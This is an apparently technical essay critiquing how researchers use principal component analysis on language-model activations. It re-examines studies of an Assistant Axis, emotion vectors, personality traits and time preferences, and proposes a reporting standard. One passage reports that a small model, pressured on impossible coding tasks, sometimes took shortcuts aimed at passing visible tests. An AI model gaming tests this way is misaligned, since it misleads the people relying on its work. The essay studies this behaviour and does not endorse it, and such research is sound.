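Once a component has passed a test, researchers usually want to know which variables drive it. An ordinary correlation test between each variable and the component is circular, because the component is computed from those variables. For ten unrelated probes and 50 prompts, the average squared correlation between a probe and the first component equals that component's share of the variance, about 0.19. The usual 5% threshold for a squared correlation is 0.078, so more than half of the probes would typically seem to belong to a component that is only noise.

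The jackstraw, which Neo Christopher Chung and John Storey published in 2015, corrects for the circularity of testing variables against components computed from those same variables. It shuffles the values of a few variables and recomputes the components. The shuffled variables have no real relationship with the new components, but they had the same chance to influence them. Repeating this many times shows how strong an association circularity alone can produce, and a real variable's association must be stronger than that to count. The method suits data with thousands of genes or network units, where shuffling a few hardly changes the components, but with ten probes, shuffling even one can change them considerably.

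### Counts from single cells

Single-cell sequencing counts the RNA molecules from each gene in each of thousands of cells. Most counts are zero, and the total count varies greatly between cells. The noise therefore has a different variance in every row and column, which violates the assumptions of both the Marchenko–Pastur law and the permutation test.

In *Understanding parallel analysis methods for rank selection in PCA*, Hong, Sheng and Dobriban (2019) simulated data in which 10% of the rows had a noise variance of 1 and the others 0.4. Shuffling each column mixed the noisier rows with the rest, which made the largest noise eigenvalues too small, so the test kept too many components. Instead of shuffling, they multiply each entry by a random sign, which breaks the correlations but leaves every entry's size in place. This method would also suit activation vectors of very different lengths,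 provided that the noise is centred and roughly symmetric.

Sign flips only partly solve the problem for single-cell data, because a fixed total makes the counts within a cell depend on each other. Hong and colleagues described this as ongoing work. In 2020, Luis Aparicio and colleagues pointed out that very sparse tables also produce large eigenvalues whose eigenvectors are concentrated on a few cells or genes, so an eigenvalue above the edge may not be biological.

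Boris Landa, Thomas Zhang and Yuval Kluger later developed biwhitening, which rescales the rows and columns until the average noise variance in each is 1. For simple count noise, the variance equals the expected count, so the scaling factors can be estimated from the counts. The noise eigenvalues then follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, and researchers can count the components above its upper edge. In 2025 Jay Stanley and colleagues extended biwhitening to other kinds of count data in a method called BiPCA. In the same year Victor Chardès combined a similar rescaling with sparse PCA, which builds components from few genes, and used random matrix theory to choose how sparse to make them. Biwhitening could also be useful for tables of how often each sparse autoencoder feature is active in each text.

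### From people and markers to prompts and concepts

The sequential test works for activations if the researcher re-estimates the noise after each component and uses an effective number of dimensions instead of the number of units. Near-duplicate prompts are like relatives in a genetic study, which geneticists can handle without discarding data. *Genome-wide association meta-analysis identifies five modifier loci of lung disease severity*, a study of cystic fibrosis, computed components from one randomly chosen member of each family and then projected the other members onto those components. An interpretability researcher can likewise compute components from one paraphrase per template and then project the remaining paraphrases onto them.

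The test for missing readings has an equivalent for model activations. A researcher can record each prompt's length, template, topic, source and final token position, then check whether any component of the activations varies with them. Randomly assigning templates to concepts before collecting the data prevents much of the confounding.

The null model is harder to transfer to activations. Patterson and colleagues argue that a formal test makes sense in genetics because a population that mates at random should have equal true eigenvalues, so any departure needs an explanation. No comparable theory predicts equal eigenvalues for activations, so we learn little about a language model by rejecting that hypothesis.

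A further problem is that interpretability researchers write their own lists of concepts, which are not random samples from any population. Geneticists also choose which people to sample, but they can measure markers across the whole genome and define a duplicate by physical linkage. Suppose ten concept vectors are perpendicular and equally long. After centring, nine components explain 11% of the variance each. If the researcher adds nine near-synonyms of one concept, such as "fear", the first component separates fear from everything else and explains 40%, although the model has not changed. Pruning the synonyms would reverse this, but the researcher would have to decide how similar two concepts must be to count as one.

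## Published claims about language models, re-examined

Several prominent claims about language models come from PCA on vectors for a written or borrowed list of concepts. Lu and colleagues used it to find an "Assistant Axis" among roles, and Sofroniew and colleagues used it to describe emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the emotion analysis on Google's Gemma 2 27B. Xing and colleagues used only six emotion vectors per analysis. *Under Pressure* (Usman, 2026) used seven vectors for ways of framing a request, and *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) used 385 personality traits. In all of these, n is the number of concept vectors and p is the number of units in a layer.

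The table compares the first shares with a null model in which the vectors point in random directions within a space of D equally filled dimensions. The last column gives the D at which such vectors would match the reported share on average. Lu and colleagues report a count of components rather than a share, so the table omits their result.

| Study | Vectors | First share | Even split | 95th percentile of null, D = 15 | D that matches the reported share |
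|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | 171 | 26–27% | 0.6% | 12% | 5 |
| Hollowell | 171 | 26.7% | 0.6% | 12% | 5 |
| Xing and colleagues | 6 | 30–46% | 20% | 50% | 8–55 |
| Usman | 7 | 59.5% | 17% | 45% | 3 |
| Geng and colleagues | 385 | 37% | 0.3% | 10% | 3 |

Nobody has measured D for these data sets. Reblitz-Richardson found participation ratios of 9 to 15 at one narrow token position, so a D of 3 or 5 would be surprising unless a few units dominate the variance. The shares for 171 and 385 vectors are therefore hard to explain as random scatter, but six random vectors would often give a share of 30 to 46%.

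### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues found that 19 components captured 70% of the variance in 377 role vectors from Llama 3.3 70B. The same share took 4 components for 448 vectors from Gemma 2 27B and 8 for 463 vectors from Qwen 3 32B. They describe the persona space as fairly low-dimensional. If every unit held independent noise, reaching 70% would take more than 200 components. However, it would take only about 10 for random vectors that fill 15 dimensions evenly, and about 18 for those that fill 30. Llama's count is therefore no lower than expected for roles scattered at random through some 30 dimensions. Gemma's count is more striking, but a few high-variance units could produce it, so it needs checking on standardised activations.

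The evidence for the first component is stronger because it recurs across models. For each component, Lu and colleagues computed its cosine with every role vector, then correlated these cosines between models. For the first component, the correlation was above 0.92 for every pair of models, while shuffling the role names would rarely produce a correlation above about 0.1. For the second, the correlation between Qwen and Llama was 0.89, but their correlations with Gemma were both below 0.61. For the third, the correlation between Qwen and Llama was 0.56, and Gemma's component was nearly unrelated to theirs.

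The later components may span a shared subspace even if they do not match one by one. Until someone compares these subspaces across models, only the first component is well supported as a shared axis. The comparison used the same role list, questions and judge for every model, so the agreement may not hold for other lists.

Including many roles twice in the matrix may exaggerate the axis. The 377 vectors for Llama come from at most 275 roles, so at least 102 roles appear twice, once as "fully" and once as "somewhat" role-playing. For Qwen, at least 188 do. The judge separated the two mainly by whether the model still identified itself as an AI, so some of the variance between Assistant-like and other characters comes from the labelling. Repeating the PCA with only the "fully" vectors would remove that variance. The analysis of 240 traits suggests that the labelling isn't the whole explanation,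 because it has no such pairs and still found a similar first component, with traits such as *conscientious* and *calm* at one end and *flippant* and *bitter* at the other.

Lu and colleagues used a contrast vector in their experiments instead of the first component. This vector is the mean activation of the default Assistant minus the mean of the "fully" role-playing vectors. They recommend the contrast vector to others because the first component in a new model may not be an Assistant axis. PCA finds whatever varies most in the list, so a list of 275 professions might give an axis from manual to office work. As a difference of means, the contrast vector also avoids the bias that comes from searching for the direction of largest variance.

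The two directions are related but not interchangeable. Their cosine was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model and above 0.60 at every layer. A cosine of 0.71 corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees, where half of each vector's squared length lies along the other. The agreement is informative because the PCA did not include the default Assistant's activation as a row. It should be compared with the agreement expected under a covariance-matched null.

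Steering adds a multiple of a vector to the activations while the model writes, to test whether that direction affects behaviour. When Lu and colleagues steered away from the Assistant, the models more often took on a human or other invented identity. Steering towards it reduced harmful answers to 1,100 prompts that asked the model to play a harmful character, and steering away slightly increased them. Together, these opposite effects are better evidence that the direction affects behaviour than the reduction alone, which general damage to the model could also cause.

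They also tried activation capping, which changes an activation h only if its projection on the axis v falls below a threshold τ:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0).

With the best settings, capping activations along the Assistant Axis cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four benchmarks. Those settings came from a sweep over layers and thresholds, so a fresh set of prompts might show a somewhat smaller reduction. The good evidence that the Assistant Axis affects behaviour thus comes from steering and capping, not from the variance it explains.

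Gemma's base model, the version before training as an assistant, gave nearly the same components as the finished model, with cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 for the first three. Lu and colleagues suggest that the axes come from pretraining, but the base model's components were computed from responses that the finished model generated, so some of the similarity may come from the text. Running the same responses through a network with randomly redrawn weights would show how much.

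### Emotions in Claude and Gemma

The emotion study has a better-balanced design. Every emotion has stories on the same 100 topics, so differences between topics largely cancel when the researchers subtract the mean over emotions. Each vector is also an average over 1,200 stories, which keeps estimation noise low.

Sofroniew and colleagues removed some unwanted variation from the emotion vectors before running PCA. They took the leading components of activations on emotionally neutral dialogues, enough to explain half of the variance there, and projected them out of the emotion vectors. On Gemma, the same step removed 18% of the variance among emotion vectors. If none of that variance lay along the first component, that component would have explained about 22% of the total before the step, compared with 26.7% after it. Readers comparing percentages between papers need to know whether each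 paper used this step.

Hollowell generated a new set of 205,200 stories with Claude Sonnet 4.5, using the original prompts, topics and emotion words, and ran them through Gemma. The first three components explained 26.7%, 13.4% and 11.6% of the variance. Hollowell also found that the original paper gives 26% and 15% for its first two components in a caption, but 27% and 14% on the axes of its figures.

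This discrepancy is smaller than the sampling error. If the 171 words were independent draws from a larger pool of emotions, the first share would have a standard error of about two percentage points. Both studies used the same words and the same model to write the stories, so the close match between Claude and Gemma does not mean that the share is known to within one percentage point. Xing and colleagues found that changing the stimuli altered the geometry of emotions more than changing the model did, and the replication changed only the model being studied.

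The word list affects the share directly, as in the example with near-synonyms of "fear". In Gemma, the vector for *afraid* has a cosine of 0.987 with *scared*, 0.983 with *frightened* and 0.933 with *terrified*. It would be useful to keep only one word from each group of words with nearly parallel vectors and recompute the share.

Human ratings of pleasantness independently support the name "valence" for the first component. Across the 45 emotions with such ratings, the component's correlation with them was 0.81 in Claude and 0.72 in Gemma. Hollowell's bootstrap interval for Gemma is 0.54 to 0.85, and none of 5,000 random reassignments of the ratings reached 0.72. Shuffling overstates the significance because it treats the emotions as unrelated, although similar words have similar vectors and similar ratings. But even if the 45 emotions counted as only 15 independent ones, a correlation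 of 0.72 would be significant at the 1% level.

The evidence that the second component represents arousal is weaker. Its correlation with human ratings of arousal was 0.66 in Claude and 0.67 in Gemma. When Hollowell ran the PCA on only the 45 rated emotions, arousal no longer matched the second component. The match also depended on using a late layer. Hollowell therefore does not count arousal as replicated, despite the nearly identical correlations. The second and third eigenvalues are close, which probably makes the individual directions sensitive to the choice of emotions and layer.

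Much of the valence axis could come from the words in the stories. At Gemma's embedding layer, where a token's vector doesn't depend on context, the valence correlation was already 0.48. The arousal correlation was only 0.18, so arousal depends more on later processing. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote that a simple embedding model might reveal similar structure, and treated the PCA as a sanity check.

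Another of Hollowell's tests is less informative than it looks. For each pair of emotion vectors u and v, it measures how strongly their projections rise and fall together over tokens of ordinary text. These correlations agreed with the cosines between the vectors at r = 0.907. But for activations with covariance matrix Σ, the correlation between the two projections is

u′Σv/√(u′Σu · v′Σv).

If Σ is the identity matrix, this equals the cosine between u and v. Random noise would therefore give perfect agreement, so 0.907 is weak evidence that the geometry reflects how emotions occur in text.

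Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether emotion vectors influence Claude's choices. They asked the model to choose between pairs from 64 activities and converted the choices into chess-style (Elo) ratings. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering closely followed the correlation between the emotion's activation and the model's original preferences (r = 0.85). This is strong evidence that individual emotion vectors influence the model's choices. The experiment did not test the first component, which is a weighted combination of all 171 vectors. Steering with that component, and with an emotion vector from which it has been removed, would show whether valence accounts for the effect.

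### Six emotions and seven framings

Usman gave Qwen 3.5 0.8B four impossible coding tasks, such as finding the maximum of any list without looking through it. After the first attempt, a follow-up message took one of eight tones, including calm, pressure, shame and curiosity, with 20 conversations per tone. Usman subtracted the mean activation for the calm tone from the mean for each of the others, scaled the seven differences to length one, and ran PCA on them. The first component explained 59.5% of the variance.

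The shared baseline isn't the main explanation for that figure, because Usman's formula centres the matrix. Without centring, seven noise vectors with one noisy baseline in common would give a similar figure, 57%. A little of the baseline error survives centring because the vectors are scaled first. Their original lengths ranged from 24 to 41, so dividing by them leaves unequal amounts of the baseline error in the seven vectors, and subtracting the mean cannot remove all of it. For errors of plausible size, the remainder would probably be only a few per cent of the variance.

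The share is above the 45% threshold for D = 15, so the seven vectors probably have some common structure, but it may have little to do with emotion. The vectors come from the last token of each response at the final layer, where activations mostly determine the next token. Responses stopped at 220 tokens, so some may have ended in the middle of a sentence or a line of code. An axis between explanations and code, or between finished and unfinished answers, could look like one between positive and negative tones. Averaging over all response tokens and repeating the analysis at a middle layer would help separate these possibilities.

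Usman reports that the first component has a cosine of 0.951 with the difference between three negative tones (pressure, threat and shame) and two positive ones (curiosity and encouragement). An arbitrary split would typically give a cosine of around 0.7, because any difference between groups of the seven vectors is a combination of the same six components, and the first of these accounts for most of the variance. There are only 210 ways to choose three vectors for one group and two for the other, so a researcher can compute the cosine for all of them. Usman chose the grouping after the fact and describes the result as exploratory.

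The behavioural results also count against using the size of an activation change as a measure of its effect. Urgency moved the activations furthest from calm, but only three of its 20 responses showed signs of a shortcut, compared with 11 of 20 for pressure, which moved them least. Part of that difference may come from responses repeating the pressure message, which mentions a "narrow shortcut" and "visible tests", because the scoring looked for those phrases. Steering with the pressure vector slightly lowered the chance that the 0.8B model chose a shortcut on four test prompts, the opposite of the expected effect. The 2B model moved in the expected direction, but the PCA describes the 0.8B model.

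Xing and colleagues also have very few vectors, but they have much more evidence besides the spectrum. They centre the six emotion vectors, remove background directions estimated from neutral stimuli, and scale each vector to length one. Random vectors in 15 dimensions would give the first component 39% of the variance on average, which is near the middle of the reported range. The first component's share therefore can't show whether these emotions have a main axis.

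A correlation with human ratings is also weak evidence when it is based on only six emotions. With six points, a correlation must reach 0.81 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level, and unrelated variables have an average absolute correlation of 0.375. Happiness is the only clearly pleasant emotion among the six, so a component that merely separates happiness from the rest would seem to track valence. Agreement across several models and collections helps, but each correlation still depends on the same six emotions.

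Xing and colleagues' held-out test gives better evidence of shared structure. They found the rotation that best matched five text-based emotion vectors with the corresponding image-based vectors, then applied it to the sixth. For three of the four image collections, the sixth pair had a cosine between 0.29 and 0.53, and all 27 comparisons exceeded a threshold computed from shuffled labels. For the fourth collection, real faces from the RAF-DB data set, only four of nine comparisons exceeded the threshold.

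The same study's steering controls are a good example to follow. Adding an image-based emotion vector to Qwen3-VL raised the log-probability of the matching emotion by 4.96 and lowered those of competing emotions by 1.43 on average. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. Steering changed the model's answer about a face's emotion in 47% of images but its answer about gender in only 2%. Removing the space spanned by the emotion vectors also harmed emotion recognition much more than removing a random space of the same dimension. These results support a claim about how the model interprets faces, even though the first component's share of the variance is unremarkable.

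### Personality traits with arbitrary signs

Geng and colleagues built their trait vectors from pairs of opposite traits, such as *warm* and *cold*. They asked Qwen 2.5-7B to respond to ten scenarios as characters known for each trait, averaged the activations for each, and subtracted one average from the other. The first component of the 385 differences explained 37% of the variance, the second 22%, and the third less than 10%. They interpret the first two as intellectual competence and social warmth.

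The choice of which pole to subtract is arbitrary. Geng and colleagues note that swapping *warm–cold* for *cold–warm* only reverses the sign of that trait's loading. This is true only if the PCA does not centre the vectors, since x and −x then contribute equally to the sum of squares. If all the trait vectors were identical, for example, centring would leave no variance, but if half of the pairs were reversed before centring, the first component would explain 100%. For vectors whose signs are arbitrary, researchers should therefore skip centring, or reverse pairs at random many times and report how much the share of variance explained changes.

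The choice of model is another reason to treat these results with care, because Reblitz-Richardson found that one unit in Qwen2.5-7B accounts for 59% of the residual stream's variance. Subtracting one pole from the other may cancel most of that unit's activity, but standardising the units and repeating the PCA would settle whether the unit still affects the result. The correlations between trait vectors should get the same check, since one very large coordinate can dominate them too.

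For external evidence, Geng and colleagues compared the correlations between trait vectors with the correlations between the same traits in 77 million human ratings of fictional characters. Across all 73,920 pairs of traits, the two sets had a correlation of r = 0.765. Random reorderings of the traits gave values around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.0037. After they excluded pairs within groups of near-synonyms, the correlation was still 0.708.

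Some of this agreement came from the design of the prompts. For each trait, they named the five characters people had rated highest and the five rated lowest. That makes 3,850 places across 385 traits, which only 877 characters filled. If people rate the same characters as cunning and ruthless, those characters appear in the prompts for both traits and make the two vectors more alike. Geng and colleagues also tried prompts without names. On the 220 traits they could compare, agreement fell from 0.775 to 0.635, so most of it remained. A PCA of the vectors from the prompts without names would be a fairer test of the two components.

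Geng and colleagues also projected the dialogue of 256 characters who did not appear in the prompts onto the trait vectors. For the median character, the resulting profile correlated at 0.33 with human ratings across all 385 traits. The trait vectors therefore contain information that transfers to another kind of text. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the model uses this information.

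### Above noise, correctly named, and used by the model

An eigenvalue above the noise can show that a component is distinguishable from noise, but not whether it represents the concept it is named after or whether the model uses it. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) contains an example in which the answers to these three questions differ.

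One paper examined how Qwen3-4B represents the choice between short-term and long-term options. In one set of prompts, the options did not mention time. For example, one choice was between troubleshooting and building new capabilities. The first principal component explained only 2 to 5% of the variance, and the two kinds of option overlapped completely on a plot of the first two components. Yet a linear probe trained on labelled examples classified them with 99.2% accuracy at layer 26. Probes trained on shuffled labels had 50% accuracy.

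A direction can separate two groups almost perfectly while accounting for little of the variance. Suppose the total variance is 100, the variance within each group along some direction is 0.1, and the two group means are 1.52 apart along it. Each mean is then 2.4 standard deviations from the midpoint, which gives about 99.2% accuracy. The distance between the means adds 0.58 to the variance along that direction, bringing it to 0.68, less than 1% of the total. PCA ranks directions by variance alone, so it could easily rank this one below dozens of others.

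The first component was too large to be noise. With several hundred examples and 2,560 units, independent noise would give it less than 0.4% of the variance. It therefore reflects some real difference between the prompts, but not the one the researchers cared about. When the options did mention time, as in "this quarter" against "20 years", the two kinds separated clearly in the PCA, and the first component explained 9.5% of the variance at layer 0. This was a larger share than before, but Rios-Sialer and colleagues attribute the separation to vocabulary.

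A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe decodes. The probe worked best at layer 26, but steering shifted the model's choices most at layers 19 to 22. At layer 22, the strongest steering that did not degrade the text multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4. Steering was much less effective from layer 23 onwards, although the probes remained accurate.

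A time horizon can be easy to read from a model's activations and still have little influence on its answer. In one test, the model had to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years, with a deadline of between one and five years. Only the smaller sum could arrive in time. The model's activations arranged deadlines in order from seconds to centuries, but it still chose the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended mostly on which option came first.

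Even in a network with only two directions, the one that explains most of the variance may have no effect on the output. Suppose activations have variance 9 along direction A and 1 along direction B, and the next layer uses only B. The first principal component is A, which explains 90% of the variance, but removing it does not change the output.

### Do activation statistics describe the data or the model?

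The two-direction example is a simple case of a broader objection to PCA and similar methods. Some interpretability researchers argue that decomposing one layer's activations mostly reveals features of the activations, which may not be the features the model computes with. For instance, if a network's inputs all lie along a complicated curve in a plane, its activations will trace a curve too, even if the network treats the two coordinates as unrelated.

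Computation also produces variation in the activations that later layers don't use. Suppose a layer of ten units approximates x², and the next layer uses only one weighted sum of those units. The activations vary in other directions because each unit responds to x differently, so PCA on the ten units will probably not return that weighted sum. The output weights define the sum, so the gradient of the output with respect to the activations gives its direction, which is the same for every input. In a deep network, the gradient changes from input to input, and the split-half results from Bell show that the leading gradient directions may not be stable either.

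Heap and colleagues got high interpretability scores from randomised networks. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, by Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, reports that random controls can produce results similar to those of a prize-winning paper on how models represent concepts. Geometric patterns can therefore look meaningful without reflecting anything a model learned.

Defenders of activation methods reply that a layer's activations are a sensible place to start because they contain everything the later layers use from it. They also argue that a description in human terms can be useful even if the model divides up the same space differently. For example, if the model treats colour and shape separately, a feature for "red square" doesn't describe how it computes, but researchers can still use the feature to see what information is present, which may be enough for monitoring.

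The strongest defence of these claims is that steering and removal can test whether a direction matters. These tests are much better evidence than a spectrum, but they don't identify the exact direction the model uses. A steering vector with a cosine of 0.71 to that direction delivers 71% of the intended push. The Assistant Axis could therefore change behaviour as reported while being 45 degrees from the direction later layers read. Comparing its effects with those of nearby vectors of the same length would help narrow down that direction.

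The objection grows stronger as a paper moves from describing a set of activations to claiming it has found the dimensions a model uses in its computation. Most of the papers here fall in between, claiming, for example, that a model organises emotions by valence. To support such a claim, a researcher should at least compare trained and randomised networks and intervene on the component itself.

### A reporting standard

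The four cases suggest six things to report with any explained-variance share or count of components.

1. **The sampling unit.** Say what a repetition would draw again, whether prompts, templates, concepts or models, and how many rows are near-duplicates. The roles that appear twice and the four words for fear both affect the leading components.

2. **n, p and the processing.** Give the size of the matrix and the smallest number of prompts behind any row. State whether the PCA used covariances or correlations, and list the centring, scaling and removal of other components in order. Seven calm-relative vectors give a different result if the researcher centres them before scaling, and trait vectors with arbitrary signs may not suit centring at all.

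3. **The null share.** Put the average and the 95th percentile under a suitable null beside the observed value. For six vectors, "46%, against an average of 39% for random vectors in 15 dimensions" gives a very different impression from "46%". A count of components needs the same comparison.

4. **An interval.** For a list of concepts, use random halves or leave out one group of synonyms at a time, instead of the ordinary bootstrap. An interval for the correlation with human ratings is not an interval for the share.

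5. **Loadings on held-out data.** Fix the component and its name, then test both on new prompts and new concepts. Someone who has called a component "valence" should predict where 20 unused emotion words will fall before computing their vectors.

6. **An intervention.** Steer with the component itself, or remove it, and compare the effect with that of random directions of the same length and similar variance. Include a behaviour that should not change, as Xing and colleagues did with gender. Without an intervention, the claim should be limited to how the activations vary.
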